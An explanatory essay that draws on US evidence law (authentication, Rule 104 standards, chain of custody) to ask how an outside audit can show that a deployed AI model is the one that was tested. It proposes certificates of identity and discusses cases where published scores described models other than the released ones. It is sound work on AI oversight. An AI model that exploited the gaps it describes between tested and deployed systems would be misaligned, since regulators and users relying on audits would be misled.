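# How the rules for authenticating evidence could inform audits of AI model behavior

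## What an AI audit claims and how courts admit evidence

An AI audit is an examination of an AI model, or of the company behind it, by people outside that company. The auditor runs tests, keeps the model's answers and writes a report. Users, insurers and regulators may rely on the report to decide how far to trust the model. But the auditor may have tested a version that the company supplied before release, while the public uses a product that runs on the company's own computers, where the company can change it at any time. Readers of the report therefore need a reason to think that the tested version and the public one are the same.

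In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose outside verification of the leading developers' safety claims. They warn that a conclusion can be accurate on the day of the assessment and misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting the model and the software around it. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse when a key assumption stops holding. This works only if someone can tell when the assumption "this is the model we tested" has stopped holding.

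Courts face a similar problem whenever a party offers an exhibit. A letter or a recording helps to decide a case only if it is what the party offering it says it is, and lawyers have long had rules about who must show that, to whom, and to what standard. In US federal courts, the main written source is the Federal Rules of Evidence, which date from 1975. States have their own versions. These rules bind courts and the parties who appear in them, but not auditors. Applying them to AI audits is an analogy, so each rule is worth using only if it helps with the auditor's problem.

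### The model under test and the product in use

A language model consists mainly of weights, typically billions of numbers that training produces. Software uses the weights to compute a reply to a user's text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable software can run the model.

Companies often release new weights, so it matters which name an audit report uses for a model. A snapshot is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that never refers to any other version. An alias is a name that the provider can switch from one snapshot to another. If the report gives only the alias, a reader who uses it a month later may get different weights and see no sign of the change.

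Most outsiders never have access to the weights of a commercial model. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send requests to the provider's computers and receive replies. Neither the customer nor an auditor who works only through the API can see what runs on those computers.

The weights are also only part of the system users interact with. Providers usually place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and the same weights can behave quite differently under different system prompts. Providers may also use quantization, which means storing or running the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory and money. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 cuts the memory for the weights by three quarters, but it also rounds the numbers, which can change the model's replies. The deployed system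 consists of the weights, the system prompt, the filters that block certain requests or replies, the routing that decides which model handles a request, the tools the model can use, and the precision at which it runs.

### Four claims in one finding

Suppose an auditor reports that a model refused 97 of 100 requests for help breaking into a computer network. A reader who relies on that statement has to accept four separate claims.

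1. The auditor tested these weights, meaning the snapshot that the report names. If the company connected the auditor to a more cautious version, by mistake or on purpose, the figure of 97 describes some other model.
2. These transcripts came from that test. A transcript is the record of what a model was given and what it produced, including any calls it made to outside tools. It is usually a text file, and people can edit text files, leave out awkward runs or mix in runs from an older snapshot.
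3. The test measures what the report says it measures. A hundred blunt requests may reveal little about how the model treats a patient attacker who rephrases. The count also depends on how the auditor decided which replies were refusals.
4. The deployed system is the tested one.

Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. An auditor can keep flawless records of a badly designed test, or design and record a test well but run it on a snapshot that the company withdraws the following week. The fourth claim matters most to the public, but it is often the hardest for the auditor to support because it concerns what the company does on its own machines after the audit.

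### What a court asks of an exhibit

The party that offers an item of evidence is its proponent, and the party it is offered against is the opponent. In a jury trial, the judge decides admissibility, which is whether the jury may consider the item. The jury then decides the item's weight, which is how much it counts as proof, and may give it none.

Evidence must pass several separate tests to be admitted, and failing any one keeps it out. In *Lorraine v. Markel American Insurance Co.* (2007), Judge Paul Grimm compared these tests to a series of hurdles the proponent must clear. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on ESI Evidence & Admissibility, Second Edition* (2021), a lawyers' guide to electronically stored information (ESI), lists them in Grimm's order. The item must be relevant and authentic. If it contains an out-of-court statement offered as true, it must fall outside the ban on hearsay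 or within an exception. It must be an original or an acceptable substitute, and the danger of unfair prejudice must not substantially outweigh its value as proof. In *Lorraine*, both sides had attached documents without authenticating them, and Grimm rejected both sets.

Authentication is easily confused with reliability. Authenticating an item means showing that it is what its proponent says it is, while reliability concerns whether a method or machine gives correct results. A printout from a badly calibrated breath-testing device can be authentic, in that it came from that device on the night claimed, and still give the wrong alcohol level for the driver.

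The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts amendments for the courts, has had to distinguish authenticity from reliability in its work on AI. In May 2026, its chair, Judge Jesse Furman, reproduced a draft Rule 707 in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). The draft, since held back for more study, would apply the reliability tests for expert testimony to AI output offered without an expert. Its explanatory note describes the threshold for authenticity as "significantly lower" than the one for reliability. A certificate can authenticate computer output, but the opponent may still object that the output is unreliable.

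The same note adds that machine output that passes the reliability test automatically satisfies one of the listed ways of authenticating it, which is to show that the process "produces an accurate result". Auditors should be careful with that shortcut. Proof that a test is an excellent measure of hacking ability does not show which weights the auditor ran it on, so an audit needs separate evidence for each question.

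### Two standards of proof

Whether an exhibit can be admitted often depends on a disputed fact, which the judge must deal with before the jury sees the exhibit. Rule 104 sets two standards for doing this.

Under Rule 104(a), the judge decides most of these preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified as an expert or whether a hearsay exception applies. The rule doesn't state a standard of proof, but the U.S. Supreme Court supplied one in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An FBI informant had arranged to sell a kilogram of cocaine to a man named Lonardo, who said on a recorded call that a "gentleman friend" had questions about it. Bourjaily met Lonardo in a hotel parking lot, and Lonardo put the cocaine in Bourjaily's car, where agents also found more than $20,000 in cash. Prosecutors wanted to use Lonardo's recorded words against Bourjaily, which they could do only if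 the two men belonged to the same conspiracy. The Court held that the judge had to find that fact by a preponderance of the evidence, which means more likely than not. This standard governs admission regardless of the burden of proof on guilt or liability.

Under the decision, the judge could also consider the disputed recordings alongside the events in the parking lot, since pieces of evidence that are weak alone can prove a point together. An auditor can similarly combine a company's log, a signed statement and a comparison of outputs, provided the three do not all rest on the company's word. Under the same decision, an opponent who fails to keep an item out can still attack its value in front of the jury.

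Rule 104(b) sets the lower standard. It applies when an item is relevant only if some other fact is true, and it requires "proof sufficient to support a finding" of that fact. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Huddleston v. United States* (1988). Huddleston had sold stolen videocassettes, and the dispute was over whether he knew they were stolen. Prosecutors offered evidence that he had also sold new television sets for $28 apiece. This was relevant to his knowledge only if the televisions were stolen too, and the direct evidence of that was limited to the price, the large number on offer and the lack of a bill of sale. Huddleston argued that the judge should first have to find it more likely than not that the televisions were stolen. The Court unanimously disagreed, holding that the judge need only decide whether a jury could reasonably find the fact by a preponderance of the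 evidence. The judge considers all the evidence in the case, which here included Huddleston's dealings in other stolen goods from the same supplier, but does not weigh credibility or make his own finding on the fact. The proponent may supply the missing proof later in the trial, but if that proof is not supplied, the judge must tell the jury to disregard the item.

The lower standard, Rule 104(b), has the same "more likely than not" threshold as Rule 104(a), not a lower percentage. Under Rule 104(a) the judge's own estimate must meet that threshold, while under Rule 104(b) it is enough that a reasonable juror's could. Suppose a judge puts the chance that a fact is true at 40 percent but accepts that a reasonable juror could put it at 60. The judge must find that the proponent has failed under Rule 104(a), but the item goes to the jury under Rule 104(b).

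Authentication falls under the lower standard. According to the Sedona Conference, the judge screens the evidence, the fact finder makes the ultimate decision, and the barrier is "not a particularly high" one. In *United States v. Safavian* (2006), the court said it did not need to find that the emails were what the prosecution claimed, only that there was enough evidence for a jury to find that they were.

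### The 2026 proposals to amend Rule 104

On May 7, 2026, the advisory committee voted without opposition to seek public comment on amendments to both halves of the rule. The amendment to Rule 104(a) would write the *Bourjaily* standard into the text, requiring the proponent to establish a preliminary fact by a preponderance of the evidence unless the rules provide otherwise. The more substantial amendment, to Rule 104(b), would abolish "conditional relevance" as a separate category. All questions of relevance would then depend on whether the jury "could reasonably find" that the item makes some fact that matters to the case more or less probable.

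The argument for abolition comes largely from Ronald Allen, a law professor who addressed the committee. Allen argues that all evidence depends on some further premise to be relevant, and that only the source of that premise varies. In a case about nitrogen fertilizer, for example, jurors in Iowa already know that it is dangerous, while jurors in New York need evidence of the danger. Some committee members doubted that the present rule causes trouble. One, who had both litigated and presided over trials, called the amendment a fix in search of a problem. But the committee's review of the cases had found some courts applying the lower standard to questions that belong under the higher one.

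The judiciary's Standing Committee approved publication of the proposed amendment to Rule 104 in June. According to the U.S. Courts, the comment period runs from August 14, 2026 to February 15, 2027, so the existing text remains in force for now. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, expects the concept of conditional relevance to disappear soon. The minutes of the May meeting give December 1, 2028 as the earliest date another evidence rule could have taken effect if the committee had published it this summer, and Rule 104 would presumably follow the same schedule.

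The amendments would change little for authentication. In its note, the committee lists Rule 901, the authentication rule, among those that call for a lower standard, and treats "could reasonably find" as equivalent to the old phrase. Allen's fertilizer example may be more useful to auditors than the new wording. An engineer who reads that a company quantized a model after the audit knows that the results may no longer hold, but a general reader needs the report to explain that quantization can change a model's behavior.

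### Matching the claims to the legal questions

| Claim in the audit | Legal question it resembles | Standard in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested these weights | Authentication of an object | A jury could reasonably find it |
| These transcripts came from that test | Authentication of a record | A jury could reasonably find it |
| The test measures what the report says | Reliability of an expert's method (Rule 702) | The judge finds it more likely than not |
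| The deployed system is the tested one | Relevance that depends on a fact | A jury could reasonably find it |

The last row raises the same issue as the television sets in Huddleston. A test result is relevant to the product the public uses only if the auditor tested that same system, just as the sale of the televisions was relevant to Huddleston's knowledge only if they were stolen. An auditor could also bring the fourth claim under authentication by describing the report from the start as a test of the product now on sale. The standard would be the same, because authentication tests an item against whatever its proponent says about it.

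Auditors should hesitate before adopting the lower standard along with the question. The committee's note justifies that standard on the grounds that the jury is in as good a position as the judge to decide these matters, and that the item is unlikely to mislead the jury. This reasoning is plausible for a letter or a set of television sales, where jurors hear both sides and use ordinary experience, but much less so for the weights behind an API. The reader of an audit report cannot inspect the weights, and may never hear from anyone with a reason to dispute what the company says about them. For the first and fourth claims in particular, evidence that would be enough to get an exhibit in front of a jury may leave that reader with no good way to decide whether to believe it.

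## What it means for the deployed model to be the evaluated one

To authenticate an item in US federal court, the party offering it (the proponent) must meet Rule 901(a) by producing "evidence sufficient to support a finding that the item is what the proponent claims ..." The proponent chooses the claim, and the judge measures the proof against it. A prosecutor who offers a knife may claim that it is the murder weapon, or only that an officer found it in the defendant's kitchen, which takes much less proof.

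An auditor has the same freedom. An invoice might be enough to prove "we tested a model called Harbor", because the claim is vague enough to fit almost any version at any settings, but a reader learns little from that proof. "We tested the system that has answered every Harbor customer since March 15" is more informative, but it may be impossible to prove from outside the company.

### How much the proponent has to claim

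Johnson (2025), in *What Authentication Requires*, distinguishes two readings of the rule. On the prescriptive reading, the proponent must offer enough proof of every fact that the item's relevance depends on, even if no witness has asserted that fact. On the descriptive reading, which Johnson defends, the proponent must support only what it claims.

The main example is *People v. Walker* (2018), a California murder case under a similar state rule. Police never recovered the gun, but they found eight nine-millimeter shell casings at the scene and a photo on Deonte Walker's phone of him holding what looked like a nine-millimeter handgun. The defense objected that nobody had shown that the guns in the phone's photos were real, or that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court held that the prosecution had done enough by authenticating the pictures as "gun photos found on defendant's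 phone". Under the prescriptive reading, the jury would not have seen them.

The drafters of the rule favored the prescriptive reading, calling authentication "a special aspect of relevancy" in their original note (reproduced in GovInfo, 2011). Johnson says most courts agree, and often require proof of who wrote a text message even when the witness claims only to have taken a screenshot. Johnson objects that evidence can be relevant without such proof. The photo made it more likely that Walker had the murder weapon, even if this gun probably wasn't it, because most people don't have a nine-millimeter handgun. Juries often have to conclude that one of several possibilities is true without knowing which, and evidence for any of them helps.

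The descriptive reading seems to let a party escape its burden by claiming very little, but Johnson answers that authentication guards against over-claiming and leaves under-claiming to other rules. A judge can exclude a modestly described item as irrelevant, or because it would mislead the jury more than it would help. A party that later enlarges its claim must also prove the larger one. In *United States v. Samet* (2006), prosecutors introduced papers as documents seized from an office. When a postal inspector then testified that some of the handwriting was a defendant's, the court held that this testimony also had to satisfy Rule 901. A court may also treat a party as making a claim it hasn't stated. For example, someone who offers a signed letter without disowning the signature is in effect claiming that the signer wrote it.

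The descriptive reading lets auditors make a narrow claim and prove it well. But in court, a judge can throw out a claim too narrow to matter, and an audit report usually has no reader with that power. Johnson quotes the evidence scholar John Wigmore, who thought that if a witness to a horse theft had a horse brought into court, the jury would tend to believe the rest of the story. A familiar product name on the cover of an audit report may have a similar effect on its readers.

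The best remedy is probably to borrow imputation by holding a report to whatever its title and summary lead readers to believe, unless it plainly disclaims that. *Samet* applies when a developer quotes a March audit in an April sales brochure. The brochure makes a new claim about the April product, so the developer must provide new proof of it.

### Three senses of "the same model"

A deployed model can be "the evaluated one" in more than one sense. Suppose that on March 1 a developer tests a snapshot called harbor-0301, which refuses 97 of 100 requests for help breaking into a computer network. On March 15 the developer releases it under the alias "harbor", with the same system prompt and filters as in the test. On April 1 the developer rewrites the system prompt and quantizes the weights from 16 bits per number to 4, but keeps the alias. In May a customer reads the March figure and wants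 to know whether it describes the model she is using.

In the strictest sense, two models are the same if their files match bit for bit. By this test, the weights are the same on March 15 but not on April 1, because quantization changes nearly every number. The test is appealing because nobody has to judge which differences matter, and anyone with both files can check whether they match by comparing hashes.

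However, matching weights do not guarantee that the deployed model behaves like the evaluated one. If the developer had changed only the system prompt on April 1, the weights would still have matched, but the model might have become far more willing to help with break-ins. An auditor can extend the test to every file in the deployed system, but the system would then fail if the developer corrected a typo in the system prompt. It would also fail if the developer saved the same weights in another file format, which changes nothing for the user.

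Two systems can be the same in the sense that their behavior is indistinguishable, meaning that their answers to a stated set of prompts differ no more than two batches of answers from a single system would. The comparison needs batches because a model's answers are usually partly random. This sense covers the whole deployed system, and an outsider can test for it through the API without seeing company secrets.

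Its weakness is that it can detect only changes that show up in replies to the prompts the auditor sends. Suppose a change makes a model that never gave dangerous help start giving it on one request in 10,000. An auditor who sends *n* typical requests will see at least one such reply with probability 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^*n*. That probability is about 10 percent for 1,000 requests, and reaching 95 percent takes about 30,000.

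Small changes can also add up. Each week's version may be indistinguishable from the one before even though the twentieth is plainly different from the first, so the auditor must always compare the current version with the one originally tested. The test can also fail for trivial reasons, since Harbor's new system prompt might make every answer shorter, which would be easy to detect, but leave the refusals unchanged.

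Sameness can be defined relative to a particular result. The deployed system then counts as the same if it matches the tested one in every respect that could change that result by more than a stated margin. Courts treat physical evidence in much the same way. In *Four Rules to Establish That Your Evidence Is Legit*, Rossi (2023) draws on a long career as a federal prosecutor and writes that the aim in drug cases is to show that the drug is in "substantially the same condition" as when police seized it. Rossi also cites a 1980 appeal in which the court considered whether evidence had been altered "in any material aspect". A torn evidence bag need not matter if the powder inside is still the powder that police seized.

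Under this test, the finding about refusals can't be relied on after the April 1 changes until someone repeats the 100 requests, because the new system prompt and the lower precision could each affect refusals. Chance alone could produce a score of 94, but a score of 80 would be hard to explain by chance. If the score were 80, the developer still wouldn't know which change was responsible, because it made both on the same day.

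The main objection is that someone has to decide which changes could affect the result. Engineers can't reliably predict from a system prompt's wording how often a model will refuse, and the person deciding often works for the developer, which saves money if the change counts as harmless. It is also awkward for readers that one system can be "the same" for one finding and "different" for another.

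Even so, an audit should certify this sense, because it is the only one tied to what the reader relies on. The danger of self-serving judgments is manageable if every change to the weights, precision, system prompt, filters, routing or tools suspends the finding until someone repeats the test or publishes a reason why the change can't matter. The other two senses then supply evidence. If every file in the deployed system is identical, the finding almost certainly still holds, and if the outputs have shifted, someone should check whether it does.

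### Harder cases

Developers sometimes test a version with its safeguards removed, to find out the most a model could do for a determined attacker. That version differs from the public one in its behavior, and often in its weights. Some findings still apply to the public version. If the unguarded version cannot write working attack software, the public one presumably can't either, provided that removing the safeguards did not damage the model's skills and that the public version has no better tools. But the test does not show what the public version would refuse to do, so if the unguarded version succeeds, the public one may or may not.

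A published evaluation score may not describe a single version of a model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Anthropic reported some dangerous-capability results for Claude Opus 4.7 as the highest score across several internal snapshots, some with safeguards removed. Such a score can serve as an upper limit on what the public model can do, but it doesn't measure any one system.

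Routing raises a different problem, because there is no single deployed model to identify. Suppose a service sends 90 percent of requests to a large model that refuses 97 percent of harmful ones, and the rest to a small model that refuses 70 percent. If harmful requests follow the same split, the service refuses 94.3 percent of them overall. But an attacker who learns which requests go to the small model faces a refusal rate of only 70 percent. The auditor needs to name every model in the service, give a result for each, and describe the rule that chooses between them. If the developer won't disclose the rule, the claim should cover only the mixture of requests that the auditor sent.

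Two hosts can also serve the same weights behind different filters. Microsoft's Azure, for example, adds content filtering that OpenAI's own API does not have. A finding about harmful replies on one host is therefore weak evidence about the other, even though the weights are identical. A finding about skill at algebra probably holds for both, since the filters should rarely act on algebra. An audit report should name the host as well as the model.

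### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes produce a rating for each model and a public ranking. On April 5, 2025, Meta released the weights of the model Llama 4 Maverick. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised Maverick's value for money "with an experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena, placing it second in the ranking.

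The version of Maverick that people could download was a different model from the one on LMArena. Users noticed that Maverick behaved very differently on LMArena than elsewhere, and Interconnects' newsletter post *Llama 4* reports that this was true even with the system prompt Meta recommended. The post found the explanation in the wording of Meta's announcement.

On April 8 LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, with the prompts, answers and votes. In them, the variant wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). When LMArena adjusted for style, the variant fell from second place to fifth. By April 12 the site had also tested the released version, which ranked 32nd. The Decoder cautioned that the scores of neighboring models were often very close, so the drop in rank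 may exaggerate the difference in quality.

Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, attributed the uneven quality users were seeing to hosts that had not yet set the model up properly. A badly configured copy of the right weights can look like the wrong weights to someone who sees only the answers. But bad configuration could not explain the LMArena score, because Meta had submitted a different version of the model there. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, LeCun said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

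Meta's claim was literally true, since an experimental chat version did score 1417. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that LMArena did not forbid customized versions, and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name of the one it submitted. But Meta did not disclose that the result didn't apply to the public model. By using the score to advertise Maverick, Meta implied that it did, and a few qualifying words seem too little to cancel that implication.

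In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena similarly wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customized to appeal to voters. LMArena added the released version to its ranking and announced that it was updating its policies in favor of "fair, reproducible evaluations".

### OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out the rule that transforms a few colored grids and applies it to a new grid. On December 20, 2024, the foundation reported that a preview of OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7 percent on the first version of the test, and 87.5 percent with about 172 times as much computing. OpenAI released a model named o3 on April 16, 2025.

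The mismatch became known when OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the released o3 was a different model from the one tested in December. The released versions were all smaller, and OpenAI had tuned them for chat and use in products. OpenAI had trained the December model on 75 percent of the test's public training puzzles, but told the foundation that it had not trained the released model on ARC-AGI data. The foundation relabeled the December scores "o3-preview" and tested the released model, which scored 41 percent at its low reasoning setting and 53 percent at medium.

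Because so much had changed at once, the scores cannot show how much of the drop came from any one cause. The December results were accurate for the system the foundation tested, but anyone who chose the released o3 because of them was relying on results from a model OpenAI never sold. The preview also gained nearly 12 points from extra computing alone, so a score means little unless the report states how much computing the model used.

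### What a certificate of identity should contain

The ARC Prize Foundation eventually labeled its December scores more precisely. An auditor can be this precise from the start by attaching a certificate of identity to each finding. For the imagined Harbor model, the certificate for the March test would compare with the facts after the April change as follows.

| Field | Test on March 1 | Service from April 1 |
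|---|---|---|
| Weights | harbor-0301, with its hash | Quantized copy, with a new hash |
| Precision | 16 bits per number | 4 bits per number |
| System prompt | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Filters | Version 1, on | Version 1, on |
| Routing | One model, no routing | One model, no routing |
| Tools | None | None |
| Sampling settings | Default randomness, one attempt per request, fixed length limit | The same |
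| Dates | Tested March 1, in service March 15 to 31 | In service from April 1 |

The sampling settings control how the model produces an answer from its weights. They include the randomness in its choice of words, the limit on the length of its answer or reasoning, and the number of attempts it gets. A model that refuses 97 percent of the time on one attempt may be far more likely to comply at least once if an attacker can ask 50 times and keep the best reply.

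Some developers will want to keep their system prompts and filters secret. The auditor can hold the full text in confidence and publish only a version number and a hash, which commits the developer to that text without revealing it. If the auditor could not determine something, such as the numerical precision of a model behind an API, the auditor should write "not known" on the certificate so that readers can see the limits of the claim.

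Each certificate also needs to state the finding it supports and the changes that would suspend it. Harbor's would read "refused 97 of 100 requests for help breaking into a network; suspended by any change to the fields above". The customer who looked it up in May would see that the weights, the precision and the system prompt had changed, and would know that the refusal figure applied only until March 31.

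## Chain of custody from evaluation to deployment

Harbor's certificate of identity describes the system on two dates, but a reader who relies on it must also trust that the record is complete. The developer says that it released the same weights the auditor had tested and that nothing else changed before April 1. Courts test assurances like these by asking for a chain of custody, a record of who held an item, when, and what they did to it.

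### Which exhibits need a chain

Many exhibits don't need a chain of custody. In *U.S. v. Cardenas* (1989), the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit explained that if an item is unique, easy to identify and resistant to change, a witness can simply testify that it is the right one. A pistol with a serial number would normally qualify, but a bag of white powder doesn't, because it looks like any other and someone could swap it or add to it. For an item like that, the party offering it needs a chain of custody complete enough to make substitution or tampering improbable.

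*Cardenas* shows how much imperfection in a chain of custody a court will accept. Police in Albuquerque searched Martin Cardenas's truck and found a brown paper bag containing a plastic sack of cocaine. One officer took sole custody of the evidence and later carried it, sealed, to the evidence room with nobody watching. The technician there never received a paper bag. The officer died a month before the trial, and a colleague could say only that the sack in court looked like the one he had seen at the arrest. The appeals court still upheld the admission of the cocaine.

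A chain of custody has to show that each holder passed the item to the next, and in what condition. North Carolina lets prosecutors prove this with signed statements if the defendant doesn't object. According to *Real Evidence* (2024), a UNC School of Government guide to the state's law, each holder states that he or she delivered the described item to the next person on or about a given date. The guide adds that when an item matters because of a test result, a missing chain may mean that the party offering it has failed to show it is relevant. Audit findings are test results, so this warning applies to them too.

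A change to a piece of evidence, like a tear in its bag, matters only if it is material. North Carolina courts have admitted rock cocaine that had crumbled to powder, but excluded drugs after an officer combined substances found in a defendant's living room. Saving a model's weights in a different file format is like crumbling the rock, while training the model further is more like combining the substances, because a test of the changed model no longer shows how the original would have behaved.

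### Rusty links and missing links

A gap in the chain usually affects an item's weight, not its admissibility. The best-known statement of this rule is in the first footnote of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009). Prosecutors in Boston had used sworn certificates from laboratory analysts to prove that seized bags contained cocaine, without calling the analysts as witnesses. The Court held that the defendant had a right to confront the analysts. The dissenting justices feared that everyone who had touched a sample would now have to appear in court.

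Justice Antonin Scalia answered in the footnote that the prosecution must establish the chain, but need not call "everyone who laid hands on the evidence". Quoting an earlier case, he wrote that gaps in the chain "normally go to the weight of the evidence rather than its admissibility". Prosecutors choose which steps are important enough to prove, but if the defendant objects, any testimony they use must be live. Giannelli had similarly concluded in *Chain of Custody and the Handling of Real Evidence* (1983) that the party offering the evidence should prove at least the major links through witnesses.

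The word "normally" allows for exceptions, as in the First Circuit's *United States v. Ladd* (1989). William Massey died after an evening of taking drugs, and prosecutors charged Gary Ladd with distributing heroin. A state laboratory kept Massey's blood and urine in a loosely tied bag in an easily accessible refrigerator, with minimal cross-checking. The court criticized the sloppiness but accepted the laboratory's results because "some links in the chain were rusty, but none were missing".

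The state laboratory then sent some of the blood to a private laboratory for a more precise test. The sample left as T87-1938-BBO, but the private laboratory logged it as T87-1936-BBO. Someone later altered the 6 to look like an 8. Prosecutors never explained who did this or why, and they didn't call the employee who released the sample, the courier, or the employee who logged it in. They also didn't show whether another specimen had the number T87-1936-BBO. The First Circuit held that the judge should have excluded the private laboratory's results, but it upheld the conviction because ample other evidence showed that the drug was heroin.

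The wrong digit did more damage than the insecure refrigerator, though it seems a smaller lapse, because no competent evidence showed that the private laboratory had tested Massey's blood. A chemist had testified that the state laboratory followed its usual procedures with Massey's samples. The mismatch might have had an innocent explanation, but the court rejected the evidence because the prosecution made almost no effort to provide one.

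### The links for a model

Investigators of digital evidence use a version of the same method. They collect the evidence, preserve it, examine it and report what they found. To preserve a hard disk, for example, they immediately compute a hash of its contents, store a copy that nobody can alter, and log every transfer. Anyone who doubts the report can check it against the copy.

For a commercial model, the chain from evaluation to deployment has six links. It starts with a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training.

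| Link | Who holds the model | What could change |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoint | Developer | The developer saves many checkpoints and may keep training the chosen one |
| Copy given to evaluators | Usually the developer, which provides API access; sometimes the evaluator, which receives the weights | The developer may supply an earlier checkpoint or one without safeguards |
| Evaluation run | The same party | The developer may update the model during the test; the evaluator may alter settings between runs |
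| Published report | Developer | The report's authors may name only a model family, or combine scores from several snapshots |
| Release | Developer and any outside hosts | Further training, quantization, a new system prompt or new filters |
| Daily serving | Developer and hosts | A re-pointed alias, or changes to the system prompt, filters, routing or tools |

When a police officer hands a sample to a chemist, both can describe the handover, and either can contradict the other. A commercial model may never change hands this way, because the developer holds it from training through deployment and an evaluator with API access never takes possession. The chain of custody for a model is therefore mostly the developer's own record of how it changed the model, with few outside witnesses.

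### The Silent Updates scorecard

In their August 2026 study *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall measured how much of this chain outsiders can check. They define a silent update as a change that materially affects what users experience and is made without a matching public disclosure. A new filter can count as one even if the model's weights stay the same.

The study covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models for customers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. The scorecard has 29 questions on version names, change logs, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the retirement of old models, the traceability of safety evaluations, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring.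 Four separate questions apply to hosts.

One rater scored the companies from public documents and ordinary API access, linking every score to a quoted passage. A co-author then checked whether each passage justified its score and whether the rater had treated similar evidence alike. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples before accepting the result. But no second rater scored the companies independently, so the study doesn't measure how often two raters would agree.

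The nine providers averaged 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, although Meta's API had restricted access for part of the study, which limited what the rater could verify. The totals are a poor guide to chain of custody, and the individual answers are more useful. A numerical question, such as how many days' notice a company gives before retiring a model, is worth up to three points, while a yes-or-no question, such as whether a safety report names the evaluated version, is worth only one. OpenAI scored zero on the question about the evaluated version despite having the highest total.

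| What an outsider can find | Providers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of how to request one fixed snapshot | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot each alias refers to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the evaluated snapshot | 1 |
| A way to tie an API response to an evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 |
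| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 |

These results suggest that companies do test their models. Most publish substantial safety results, and Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.7 is more than 200 pages long. But they don't provide binding, a link that an outsider can check between an evaluation result and the system now in service.

Anthropic is the only company that names the snapshot it evaluated. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its documentation has given fixed model identifiers, and the Opus 4.7 report states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall say this only partly meets their criterion, because some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest from several internal versions.

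The score of zero for tying responses to evaluations reflects a strict standard. An Anthropic customer could see a snapshot's name in an API response and find the same name in the safety report. But Anthropic supplies both names, and the customer cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the response are the ones Anthropic evaluated. The chain of custody is nearly complete only if the reader takes Anthropic's word that they match.

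The chain is even weaker for chatbot users. None of the seven companies in the sample with both a chatbot and an API disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was using. A finding from API tests may therefore not apply to the app that most of the public uses, and a regulator who sees the app misbehave can't tell whether businesses using the API face the same problem.

Outside hosts add more branches to the chain of custody. Together AI was the only one of the seven to disclose the numerical precision of individual models. It served OpenAI's freely downloadable gpt-oss-120b at roughly 4 bits per number, while Groq served the same weights at an undisclosed precision. Hosts also retire models on their own schedules. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days later. Better records are feasible, since Replicate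 already identifies each version it hosts by a hash of its contents.

### GPT-5 and deepseek-chat

The study's main worked example is GPT-5, one of the best-documented models in the sample. OpenAI published a 40-page system card, which is a report on a model's testing and safety, with scores for several categories of harmful content. In the card, OpenAI calls the evaluated systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, but doesn't say which of the API's dated snapshots, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, produced the scores. OpenAI's usage policies don't identify the snapshot either, because they apply to the whole service and not to particular versions.

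This is closer to the private laboratory in *Ladd* than to the insecure refrigerator, because two records use different labels for what is supposed to be the same item and no public document connects them. The parallel doesn't suggest that OpenAI tested the wrong model, just as the mismatched number didn't prove that the laboratory had tested someone else's blood. But OpenAI could presumably connect the records with one sentence naming the snapshot, which makes the omission harder to excuse.

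The name deepseek-chat illustrates a failure later in the chain. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, introduced the name in May 2024 and kept it working while replacing the model behind it, through ten documented releases over 19 months. DeepSeek recorded the releases in its public notes, so they don't fit the study's definition of a silent update very well. A reader who knew the date of an audit could use the notes to work out which release the auditor had tested, so a report's date can be enough to identify the model behind a changing alias if the provider keeps good public notes.

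DeepSeek has since replaced the name deepseek-chat, but it still points existing names to new models. In April 2026, the company announced in its change log that deepseek-chat would stop working on July 24 and would lead to the new V4 Flash model until then (DeepSeek, 2026). It later upgraded V4 Flash by redoing the last stage of its training, and noted that this affected the API but not the models in its app and on its website. When V4.1 Flash came out, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash but temporarily routed requests for "deepseek-v4-flash" to the new model. Users might expect the model behind a name like deepseek-chat to change, but "deepseek-v4-flash" appears to specify a version, so redirecting it is more likely to mislead anyone who hasn't read the log.

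### When a change should reopen an audit

Laws and company policies often require new disclosure or testing after a "material" or "substantial" change, without specifying how large the change must be. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger, each with its own consequence, but leave the exact thresholds open.

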